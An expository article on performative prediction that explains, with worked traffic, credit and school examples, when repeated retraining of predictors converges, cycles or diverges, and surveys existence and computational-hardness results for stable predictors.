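# Do Iterated Best-Response Predictors Converge, Cycle or Diverge?

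## The retraining loop and its possible fates

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies predictors that change what they predict. A traffic forecast moves drivers from one road to another, and a credit score sets the interest rate a borrower pays. The data collected afterwards partly reflect the predictor itself, and the trainer uses those data to build the next one. Each new predictor is therefore the best response to a world that its predecessor helped to shape. The sequence of predictors may settle, swing back and forth forever, or run to an extreme. The outcome depends on how strongly and in which direction people react, and on what the trainer does with the data.

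### A forecast that drivers act on

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), uses the example of a crowd leaving a concert throughout. An accident partly blocks the main road, and a navigation app predicts that a small country road will be faster. If a handful of drivers follow the advice, they get home sooner and the prediction holds, but if most of the crowd follows it, the country road fills up and the prediction fails, even though it fitted the traffic when the app made it.

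Traffic engineers worked on this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Bottom (2000), in *Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance*, divided the loop into three steps: road conditions determine the message drivers get, the message determines the routes they choose, and the routes determine the road conditions. Bottom calls a forecast consistent if it still holds after drivers have reacted to it. An inconsistent forecast can make overall traffic worse than it would have been with no forecast. *The Anticipatory Route Guidance Problem* (Bottom, Kachani and Perakis, 2006) gives the example of a congestion warning that sends drivers all at once to a parallel road with less capacity, leaving the original road clear.

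If the forecaster is retrained on each day's traffic, tonight's jam on the country road leads the next forecast to steer people away from it. They crowd the main road instead, the country road stays empty, and the forecaster is retrained again.

Unlike traffic forecasts, which tend to undo themselves, credit forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that gave the field its definitions, opens with the example of a bank that estimates an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so default becomes more likely.

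### What the trainer is looking for

A predictor has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the data that the world produces once a predictor with those parameters is in use. In the map's basic form, the same predictor always leads to the same data, regardless of what came before. This assumption is a considerable simplification, because drivers, for example, remember the traffic jam they sat in last week. Researchers have since relaxed it.

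A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the predictor θ does on a data point z. Retraining replaces θ by the predictor with the least expected loss on the data that θ induced:

θ_next = the θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)], where z comes from D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization. The formula varies θ′ but holds D(θ) fixed, so the trainer chooses the new predictor as if it would not influence the data.

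The goal of retraining could be either a stable predictor or an optimal one. A stable predictor brings about data on which no other predictor has a lower loss. An optimal predictor has the lowest loss when each predictor is evaluated on the data that it would itself bring about.

Retraining leaves a stable predictor unchanged, which is why *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents stability as the cure for a loop in which developers keep retraining to correct for shifts that their own last model caused. But a stable predictor may be far from the best one. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) likens it to an echo chamber, because no other predictor has a lower loss on the data that the stable predictor generates, though another might have a lower loss on the data that would result from deploying that other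 predictor instead.

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the stable predictor differs from the optimal one. A coin carries a mark x, either +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability 1/2 + μx + bθx, while the predictor announces a probability of 1/2 + θx. Here μ is the coin's own bias and b is how strongly the announcement affects the outcome. Under squared loss, the stable predictor is θ = μ/(1 − b) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2b).

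When μ = 0.2 and b = 0.2, the stable predictor announces a 75% chance of heads for a coin marked +1, and 75% of tosses land heads. The optimal predictor announces 83%, and only 77% land heads. It is miscalibrated but has a lower expected loss (0.1833 against 0.1875), because its more extreme forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the loss learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means pushing the world to where it is easier to fit.

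Stability is also easier to check than optimality in practice. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a trainer can check for stability just by collecting data under the current predictor, retraining, and seeing whether the same predictor comes back. Checking for optimality would require knowing how every other predictor performs in the world that would result from using it, and the trainer has not seen those worlds.

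### A loop simple enough to solve

Let the predictor be a single number θ, a forecast of some average, and let the average outcome be a + bθ. The constant a is the average outcome under a forecast of zero. The feedback coefficient b is the amount by which the average outcome moves when the forecast rises by one unit. A positive b makes forecasts self-fulfilling and a negative b makes them self-negating. Under squared loss the best forecast of a quantity is its average, so retraining gives

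θ_next = a + bθ.

Perdomo and colleagues used this loop, with a = 1, to prove that retraining can fail. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a richer version in which the forecast differs from item to item. One example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the promising ones more prominently. In this example, the part that does not depend on the forecast might be the video's quality.

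A stable forecast θ* has to satisfy θ* = a + bθ*, which gives θ* = a/(1 − b) unless b = 1. Subtracting this equation from the retraining rule leaves

θ_next − θ* = b(θ − θ*).

Each round multiplies the gap between the forecast and the stable forecast θ* by b, so after t rounds the gap is bᵗ times its starting value. It shrinks only if |b| < 1. The forecasts stay on one side of θ* if b is positive and jump across it every round if b is negative. The table uses a = 0.3 and a starting forecast of 0.

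| b | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stable forecast | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.525 | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.591 | 0.6 | steady approach |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.2 | damped swings |
| −1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.15 | endless two-cycle |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0.300 | −0.150 | 0.525 | −0.488 | 1.031 | −1.247 | 0.12 | growing swings |
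| 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 1.200 | 1.500 | 1.800 | none | steady climb |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.750 | 1.425 | 2.438 | 3.956 | 6.234 | −0.6 | runaway |

Retraining converges from every starting point exactly when b lies strictly between −1 and 1. (Perdomo and colleagues proved a far more general theorem of the same kind, for worlds that respond weakly enough relative to the curvature of the loss.)

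Unlike the other rows, the row for b = 1 has no stable forecast, because no number satisfies θ = 0.3 + θ. The outcome is always 0.3 higher than the forecast, so when the trainer raises the forecast by 0.3, the new forecast is too low by the same amount.

With b = −1.5, there is a stable forecast at 0.12, and a forecaster who started there would stay. Anyone who starts slightly off moves further away with every round. If the spread of outcomes around their average does not depend on θ, 0.12 is also the optimal forecast, because the expected loss is (a + bθ − θ)² plus a constant and the squared term is zero only there. Retraining therefore takes the forecaster further and further from the optimal forecast, even though each new forecast is the best response to the latest data.

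### Forecasts with a floor and a ceiling

A forecast of 6.2 or −1.2 makes no sense if the quantity is a share or a probability. Suppose then that outcomes and forecasts must lie between 0 and 1, so that retraining gives a + bθ, cut off at 0 and 1. The forecasts can no longer diverge. In the table's rows for b = 1 and b = 1.5, they now climb to 1 and stop there, so the loop with b = 1 has a stable forecast, which it lacked before. In the row for b = −1.5, they now cycle between 0 and 0.3.

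The cycle can span the whole range of forecasts. Let θ be the forecast level of congestion on the country road, with 0 for empty and 1 for jammed, and take a = 1.25 and b = −1.5. The stable forecast is 0.5. A forecaster who starts at 0.6 goes on to 0.35, 0.725 and 0.163, and then reaches the maximum of 1. That forecast keeps everyone away, so the outcome is 0. The next forecast is therefore 0, which attracts everyone, so the outcome is 1. The forecasts then keep alternating between 0 and 1, each with the largest possible error.

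Strong positive feedback leads to lock-in. Suppose that forecasting a default rate of θ for a group of borrowers produces an actual rate of a + bθ, limited to between 0 and 1, with a = −0.2 and b = 1.5 chosen for illustration. The loop has an unstable resting point at 0.4. A bank that starts with a forecast of 0.45 moves to 0.475, 0.513, 0.569, 0.653, 0.780 and 0.970, and reaches 1 in the seventh round. A bank that starts at 0.35 reaches 0 in the sixth. The outcome depends on whether the first forecast is above or below 0.4, so 0.45 leads to 1 even though it is closer to 0. Two banks with identical customers and opening forecasts ten percentage points apart would end with opposite forecasts, each matching the default rate in that bank's data.

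Some cycles occur where no stable predictor exists. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is 1/2 or more, and 1 whenever it is less. No forecast matches the outcome it causes, so none is stable, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0. A forecast of exactly 1/2 is still optimal, with a loss of 0.25, while the alternating forecasts have a loss of 1 in every round.

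Farina and Perdomo argue that jumps like the one in this example are common in practice, because they arise whenever somebody acts on a cutoff, such as a physician who treats every patient above a certain risk score. Economists showed in the 1950s that if the response is continuous and stays between 0 and 1, at least one forecast would come true if published.

### Latest data, pooled data, small steps

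In all these examples, the trainer uses only the most recent data and moves all the way to the new best answer. A trainer could instead keep older data or move only part of the way.

A trainer can pool the data from all past rounds and choose the predictor that performs best on all of it, which amounts to responding to the average of the past. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) identify this as follow the leader, a standard method of online learning. They apply it to the cutoff example, where plain retraining alternates forever, and find that the pooled forecasts converge to 1/2.

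Alternatively, a trainer can use only the latest data but take a small step towards the best response. Perdomo and colleagues study this as repeated gradient descent, in which the trainer takes one step down the slope of the loss before each new deployment. With squared loss and a single number to forecast, each step moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way to the latest average outcome.

Here is what each rule does in the traffic loop with a = 1.25 and b = −1.5, starting from 0.6. The small step covers a fifth of the distance.

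| Rule | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest data | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.725 | 0.163 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All past data | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Small step | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.513 | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The cycle disappears even though the drivers react exactly as before. Similarly, in traffic simulations, the method of successive averages, which blends each new result into a running mean, reached a consistent forecast in every noisy problem that Bottom tried.

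The same remedies do not make the credit loop converge. A trainer who moves a fraction s of the way multiplies the distance to the resting point by 1 − s(1 − b) in each round. With b = −1.5 and s = 0.2, that factor is 0.5. With b = 1.5 it is 1.1, and it stays above 1 however small the step, so a bank that starts at 0.45 still drifts to 1, only more slowly. Pooling the data also only delays the drift. Both remedies work by reducing overshooting, but a self-fulfilling forecast of this kind moves away from the resting point from the first round.

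### When a limit is benign

Even if the loop converges, the outcome may not be good. A limit is benign if (1) the predictor is accurate about the world it creates, (2) its loss is near the lowest any predictor could attain once each predictor's effect on the data is counted, and (3) the people affected are no worse off as a result.

A predictor can pass one test and fail another. The stable coin predictor is perfectly accurate, but its loss is slightly above the minimum attainable. The optimal predictor attains that minimum even though its prediction about the coin is wrong.

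The credit loop is worse, because accuracy and loss together fail to separate its two outcomes. Each borrower either defaults or does not, so squared loss is zero both when the forecast is 1 and everybody defaults and when the forecast is 0 and nobody does. (At the resting point of 0.4, the loss is 0.24.) Both extremes pass the first two tests, and only the third test distinguishes them.

Predictions can also help people but turn out to be inaccurate. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss some American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and spend extra money on them. If the money works, the pupils graduate, as the district wanted, and the predictions turn out false.

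Traffic simulations provide some evidence on the third test. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with real route recommendations from several commercial services. They raised the share of drivers who follow the recommendations from zero to 100% in ten-point steps and repeated each setting ten times. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell when few drivers followed the advice, but as more did, routes converged on fewer roads and the gains often shrank. In Rome, four of the six services ended up raising emissions above the level with no followers, by as much as 9.1% for Bing Maps. In Milan, however, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22% with every driver following.

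Emissions are a rough measure of how people fare. The recommendations were also based on typical traffic conditions and did not adapt to the jams they caused in the simulation, so the figures show how one pass through the loop can affect a city, but not what repeated retraining would do.

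## Whether a stable predictor exists and can be found

Retraining can settle only if a stable predictor exists. When the predictor is a single published forecast, it is stable if it comes true after people have heard it and responded. Economists debated whether such forecasts exist long before anyone retrained a machine learning model, and they found that they do under mild conditions. Finding a stable predictor can be far harder than proving that one exists.

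### Forecasts that survive publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, even with better statistics. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, his reason was that a forecast published with enough authority changes what people do, and so changes the outcome.

Two 1954 papers, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which nobody else hears, from public ones. Publishing the correct private prediction usually makes it wrong, but a different number may be correct when published.

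Suppose a candidate would get 48% of the vote if there were no polls, and that some voters drift towards whoever they expect to win. Let the vote share after publishing a forecast p be 0.48 + 0.2(p − 0.5). Publishing 48% lowers the share to 47.6%, so the forecast is wrong. Publishing 47.5% produces a share of exactly 47.5%.

A forecast that comes true exists whenever forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1 and the outcome R(p) is a continuous function of the forecast p. R(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0 and at most 0 at p = 1, so by continuity it equals 0 at some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. On a graph of outcome against forecast, this is a point where the response curve meets the diagonal.

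The curve may touch the diagonal more than once. In the credit loop with a = −0.2 and b = 1.5, it does so at 0, 0.4 and 1. The curve may also cross the diagonal so steeply that retraining never reaches the crossing. In the traffic loop with b = −1.5, the forecast 0.5 is stable, but the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 1.

A forecaster may know that a correct public forecast exists and still be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they believe it. If the voters above reacted half as strongly, the correct forecast would be 47.8% instead of 47.5%. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's (1964) extension to farm prices, in which the market price reaches equilibrium if the public forecast is perfect and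 never does otherwise.

Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a fully believed forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible. The forecaster's main problem is then getting people to believe the forecast.

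Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) nevertheless held to the original conclusion, claiming in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative.

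### Predictors with many parameters

A machine learning predictor has many parameters, and even the best one may make errors. A stable predictor therefore only has to be the best available on the data it induces, not correct about everybody.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable predictor exists if the permitted parameters form a closed, bounded and convex set, the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters, and the distribution map's sensitivity is finite, however large. Sensitivity, written ε, is the most the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters, measured by earth mover's distance. This is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

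The pencil argument has a counterpart in higher dimensions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves some point where it is. If the loss has a single minimum for each set of data, retraining is such a map. (If there are ties, a generalisation of the theorem covers them, because the minima of a convex loss form a convex set.)

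Dropping a condition can leave no stable predictor. Without bounds, the loop with a = 0.3 and b = 1 had no stable forecast. Without convexity, the loss may have two separate low points, and a slight shift in the data can change which is lower. The best response then jumps even though the data changed smoothly.

### What a cutoff does to the argument

Finite sensitivity rules out jumps in the data as the forecast changes. In the cutoff example from Perdomo and colleagues, the response curve stays at 1 for forecasts up to 1/2, then drops to 0. It never meets the diagonal, where the response would equal the forecast, so no forecast is stable and retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

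Replacing the drop with a steep slope restores a stable forecast but does not help retraining find it. If the outcome falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a forecast of 0.5 is stable. But a forecaster who starts at 0.501 gets an outcome of 0.45, then 1, then 0, and keeps alternating between 1 and 0. The slope changes the outcome only for forecasts within 0.01 of the cutoff, and a forecaster who alternates between 0 and 1 never makes a forecast in that range.

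In one dimension, only downward jumps can remove a stable forecast. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if all its jumps go up, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. If higher forecasts always lead to more default, a bank whose refusals cause defaults therefore has a stable forecast, however abruptly it applies its cutoff.

The size of the jump matters as well. Strictly speaking, every election has a response with jumps, because votes come in whole numbers. If voters change their minds at different published figures, however, each jump is one vote high, and some forecast is wrong by no more than one vote. A cutoff makes many people respond at the same figure. In the example the drop is the full height of the square, and no forecast comes closer to its outcome than 1/2. (A trainer who picks at random among several predictors can get round this, as Farina and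 Perdomo prove.)

### A cutoff in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin's education department runs an early warning system that predicts the probability that a pupil will finish high school on time. The system adds a margin of error, usually about 0.03, to each predicted probability and labels the pupil high-risk if the sum is below 0.785. The department advises schools to help these pupils first. If the help works, the graduation rate should drop as the prediction rises past the cutoff, and a jump like this can mean that no stable forecast exists.

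Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared pupils just below the cutoff with those just above it. Pupils whose adjusted scores lie within 0.01 of the cutoff are nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff measures the label's effect. Among 1,888 such pupils, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

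Both estimates have the expected sign, but neither rules out an effect of zero. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as showing a jump, which is more than the data can support. An earlier randomised trial of early warning systems, in 73 schools across three Midwestern states, gives little reason to expect a large effect. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, while suspensions and low grades had not changed. A label also has no effect unless schools act on it, which Wisconsin recommends but does not require.

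If the effect is nevertheless 4.8 points, ignoring the margin of error, a group of pupils might have a graduation rate of 77% without the label and 81.8% with it. A forecast of 77% is below the cutoff, so the pupils would get help and 81.8% would graduate. Retraining on that result would raise the forecast to 81.8%, which is above the cutoff, so they would get no help and 77% would graduate. No forecast for this group is correct, and the retrained forecasts would keep alternating between the two numbers. But a forecast of exactly 78.5% would be wrong by only 1.5 points, so the lack of a stable forecast would do little harm.

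Any such alternation would also be slow, because the system learns from the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results are known. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, used pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The inaccuracy of the system's scores was a larger problem than the cutoff. White pupils with a predicted probability of around 35% graduated about 80% of the time, a gap far too wide for the label to explain.

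### Why finding one is a separate problem

With a single forecast and a continuous response, a stable forecast is easy to find, even if retraining leads to a cycle. The forecaster first publishes 0.5. If the outcome is higher than the forecast, a stable forecast lies between 0.5 and 1, and if it is lower, one lies between 0 and 0.5. The forecaster then publishes the midpoint of that half and repeats the process. Ten rounds narrow the range to less than a thousandth.

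This does not carry over directly to two parameters, because one may be too high while the other is too low, and correcting the first changes the error in the second. Trying every combination is impractical for larger predictors, since 20 parameters with ten values each give 10²⁰ combinations.

The strength of the world's response affects whether a stable predictor can be found. The feedback ratio is ρ = εβ/γ, where the smoothness β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change, and the strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves. In the loop with one forecast and squared loss, where only the average outcome responds, ρ is the absolute value of the feedback coefficient b. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges whenever ρ is below 1, but this left open whether a better method might find stable predictors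 when ρ is larger.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can find an approximately stable predictor in general. If the loss is convex, a predictor that meets their definition of approximate stability can be beaten by at most a small tolerance δ on the data it induces. Finding such a predictor is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1.

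PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is an enormous network of one-way links in which each node has at most one link in and one link out. The solver starts at a node with a link out and none in. The path from there cannot run into itself, because the first node has no link in and every other node has at most one, so the path must end somewhere. But following it to the end could take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

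A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. A method is fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size. A Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and finding one is PPAD-complete. Most researchers doubt that a fast method exists for this problem, but a proof that there is none would also show that P differs from NP, which is still an open question.

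### Turning a fixed-point problem into a retraining problem

The core of the proof is a way to construct, for any continuous map T from the set of permitted parameters to itself, a world in which finding a stable predictor amounts to finding an approximate fixed point of T. An approximate fixed point is a point that T moves by at most δ′, and finding one is PPAD-complete for maps in general.

1. Choose a small fraction λ. Let the world respond to a predictor θ with a single data point, z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), which lies a fraction λ of the way from θ to T(θ).
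2. Use the quadratic loss ½‖θ′ − z‖². The predictor with the least loss on this data is z itself, so retraining replaces θ by (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).
3. Retraining therefore moves θ by λ(T(θ) − θ). It leaves θ unchanged exactly when T does. If it moves θ by at most δ, then T moves θ by at most δ/λ, so setting λ = δ/δ′ gives the accuracy wanted.
4. For this loss β = γ = 1, so ρ equals the sensitivity. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most K, the sensitivity is at most (1 − λ) + λK, which is below 1 + λK. A small λ brings this bound as close to 1 as one likes.

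A fast method for finding stable predictors could also find fixed points of T. The world responds gently in this construction, with each round of retraining going only a fraction λ of the way to T(θ). Small steps like these stopped the traffic forecasts from overshooting, but they cannot make a stable predictor easy to find in every case.

Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding a stable predictor can be hard even in a very simple world, where the response is affine. This means that each coordinate of the data is a constant plus a weighted sum of the parameters, each of which must lie between 0 and 1. They started from a known PPAD-complete problem about affine maps on such a box and proved hardness for ρ up to 1 + δ/0.0147. With a tolerance δ of 0.001, the feedback ratio ρ is no more than 1.07.

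An affine problem can be hard because each parameter must stay between 0 and 1. At a stable predictor, each parameter is stuck at 0, stuck at 1, or somewhere in between. If the trainer knew which parameters were stuck at 0 and which at 1, solving linear equations would quickly give the rest, but 20 parameters allow 3²⁰ patterns, about 3.5 billion. The problem remains hard even if the trainer knows exactly how the world responds.

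The hardness does not depend on the box either. Machine learning practitioners more often limit the overall size of the parameter vector, which confines it to a ball. Anagnostides and colleagues proved hardness for essentially any bounded convex region, even with two parameters. Their proof starts from a colouring puzzle in which a triangle is divided into a fine grid of small triangles and each grid point is given one of three colours, following certain rules along the large triangle's edges. At least one small triangle must then have corners of all three colours, but finding one is PPAD-complete if the grid is exponentially fine.

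The proof gives each colour a direction, with the three directions summing to zero, and has the data pull the predictor in the average direction of the nearby colours. These pulls can cancel only where all three colours meet, so finding a stable predictor also locates the three-coloured triangle. With two parameters, the proof requires an exponentially small tolerance, because a trainer could find a rough answer by trying a coarse grid of predictors.

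### Methods that work near ρ = 1

At ρ = 1, retraining can cycle, but there are still fast methods for finding a stable predictor. If retraining never moves two predictors further apart, the new predictor G(θ) is at least as close to a stable predictor θ* as θ was, because retraining leaves θ* unchanged. So θ* lies in the half of the space nearer to G(θ), or on the boundary. Each trial rules out the other half, much as the trials with a single forecast did.

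In the loop with a = 0.3 and b = −1, for example, plain retraining alternates forever between 0 and 0.3, but two trials are enough to identify the stable forecast. Forecasting 0 leads to 0.3, so the stable forecast must be at least as close to 0.3 as to 0, which means it is at least 0.15. Forecasting 0.3 leads to 0, so by the same reasoning it is at most 0.15, and therefore exactly 0.15.

With many parameters, the ellipsoid method can be used to narrow down where θ* is. It keeps an ellipsoid around the region where θ* can still be, tests the centre, discards half and draws a smaller ellipsoid around what remains. If ρ is slightly above 1, retraining may move θ a little away from θ*, and a cut may discard the wrong half. Anagnostides and colleagues adapted the method to handle this by finding a collection of predictors that passes a similar test on average, then taking their mean. Diakonikolas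 (2025) found a different method that allows ρ to exceed 1 by more but takes longer when the tolerance is small.

| Feedback ratio | What works | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|
| ρ < 1 | plain retraining | with log(1/δ)/(1 − ρ) when ρ is near 1 |
| ρ ≤ 1 | ellipsoid method | as a power of the number of parameters and log(1/δ) |
| ρ ≤ 1 + a constant times δ⁴ | adapted ellipsoid method | as a power of the number of parameters and log(1/δ) |
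| ρ ≤ 1 + a constant times δ | Diakonikolas's method | as a power of 1/δ |
| ρ up to 1 + 68δ | no fast method known | PPAD-complete |

The last two rows both allow an excess proportional to δ, which leaves little room for better methods. When the tolerance δ is 0.01, δ⁴ is one hundred-millionth, so the adapted ellipsoid method covers only values barely above 1.

Both ellipsoid methods rely on ordinary straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one parameter, finding a stable predictor to high precision is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, a long-standing open problem. This is true even if retraining brings every pair of predictors closer together.

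A world with a ratio above 1 can still be easy to solve. The traffic loop has ρ = 1.5, and small steps solved it at once. The hardness result means that no fast method can work for every world with a ratio above 1, unless all PPAD problems can be solved fast.

### How many times the trainer must retrain

Besides computing time, the search takes real-world trials, because a trainer who does not know how people will respond has to put a predictor into use, collect data and retrain to learn what G(θ) is. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed tolerance and a ρ not far above 1. If the number doubled with each added parameter, 50 parameters would take about 10¹⁵ trials.

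This bound depends on no unproved assumption about PPAD. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis showed in 1989 that any method for finding approximate fixed points needs exponentially many evaluations of T in the worst case. In the world built above, a trial at θ returns (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ). Since the trainer knows θ and λ, each trial provides the same information as one evaluation of T, so a method that needed few trials would contradict the 1989 result.

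The bound applies to trainers who know little about the response. If a trainer knew that the response was affine and free of noise, d + 1 well-chosen trials would be enough to determine it fully for a predictor with d parameters. The trainer would still have to compute a stable predictor, which is hard in the worst case for the reasons above.

It is less clear whether the problem is hard in the settings that motivated the field. One of these is strategic classification, in which people alter their features, at some cost, to get a better decision. Finding the optimal classifier there, rather than a stable one, is NP-hard, and Anagnostides and colleagues showed that it is hard even to find a classifier that no change to a single label would improve. They also proved that finding a stable classifier is PPAD-hard if the decision-maker also sets the costs, for instance through audits and penalties.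 The question is open for the usual version with fixed costs, which they suspect is easier.

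## Why retraining converges when feedback is weak

If the feedback ratio ρ is below 1, a trainer doesn't need ellipsoids or exponentially many trials. Plain retraining converges to the unique stable predictor from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues proved this in 2020, and many later convergence results adapt their argument.

### The theorem

The theorem bounds how far apart the successors of two predictors can be, using the three numbers in the feedback ratio ρ = εβ/γ. If the predictors are a distance d apart, the data they induce are at most εd apart, where ε is the sensitivity.

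The smoothness β and the strong convexity γ limit the gradient, which is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. Moving a data point by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd. At a distance d from the lowest point of the loss, the gradient is at least γd long. (Perdomo and colleagues also require the gradient to change at a limited rate with the parameters, but their proof does not use this. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, state the theorem without it.)

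The theorem has two parts:

1. For any two predictors θ and θ′, the distance between their successors G(θ) and G(θ′) is at most ρ times the distance between θ and θ′.
2. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable predictor, and after t rounds the distance to it is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance.

The permitted parameters must form a closed convex set, but the set can be unbounded. The existence proof based on Brouwer's theorem required a bounded set. Here, weak feedback guarantees that a stable predictor exists without that requirement, and that there is only one.

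### The proof

Take two predictors θ and θ′ at a distance d from each other, and call their successors φ and φ′.

1. The successor φ′ has the least expected loss on the data that θ′ induced. On those data, the expected gradient at φ′ is therefore zero.
2. Now replace those data with the data that θ induced. The two distributions are at most εd apart, so one can turn the first into the second by moving probability an average distance of at most εd. Each move changes the gradient by at most β times its length. On the new data, the expected gradient at φ′ is therefore at most βεd long.
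3. On the new data, the lowest point is φ. By strong convexity, the gradient at φ′ is at least γ times the distance from φ to φ′.
4. Hence γ times the distance from φ to φ′ is at most βεd. Dividing by γ gives the first part of the theorem.

The world's reaction can tilt the loss by only so much, and the more sharply the loss curves, the less a given tilt moves its lowest point. (If φ′ lies on the edge of the permitted set, the gradient there need not be zero, but no step into the set lowers the loss, and the same inequality follows from that.)

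The second part of the theorem follows from Banach's contraction theorem. Suppose the first retraining moves the predictor by a distance s. The second moves it by at most ρs, the third by at most ρ²s, and so on. If ρ is below 1, these moves add up to at most s/(1 − ρ), so the predictors converge to a limit, and retraining leaves that limit unchanged. Retraining would leave any two stable predictors where they are, but by the first part it must bring two different predictors closer together, so there can be only one stable predictor.

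When ρ is below 1, the final forecast therefore does not depend on the initial one. The two banks that began with forecasts of 0.35 and 0.45 ended at opposite extremes, but with ρ below 1 they would have ended with the same forecast.

### How fast is geometric?

Retraining can converge at very different speeds. The table shows how many rounds guarantee a given reduction in the distance to the stable predictor.

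| ρ | To a tenth | To a hundredth | To a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 459 | 688 |

A lender that retrains every month would need ten months to cut the distance to a thousandth of its original value if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.99, it could need more than 57 years. The theorem assumes that borrowers respond in the same way the whole time, so in practice a loop with ρ = 0.99 may never settle.

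These figures are worst cases, but the loop θ_next = a + bθ attains them, because ρ there equals |b|. Khorsandi and colleagues asked whether a trainer could do better by keeping old datasets and weighting them. They constructed an example in which, under every such scheme, the distance to the stable predictor is still multiplied by at least about ρ/2 each round. In this example, information about the stable predictor reaches the trainer one parameter at a time, so no weighting of old datasets can reveal parameters on which those datasets hold no information.

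A predictor that is still converging slowly is also easy to mistake for one that has converged. The proof implies that the remaining distance to the stable predictor is at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times the latest change. If the last retraining changed the predictor by 0.01, it is within 0.01 of the stable predictor when ρ = 0.5, but could still be 0.99 away when ρ = 0.99.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

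If any one assumption is violated, retraining can fail to converge even when the other assumptions hold. The cutoff that made forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 shows this for the sensitivity assumption, and Perdomo and colleagues gave an example for each of the others.

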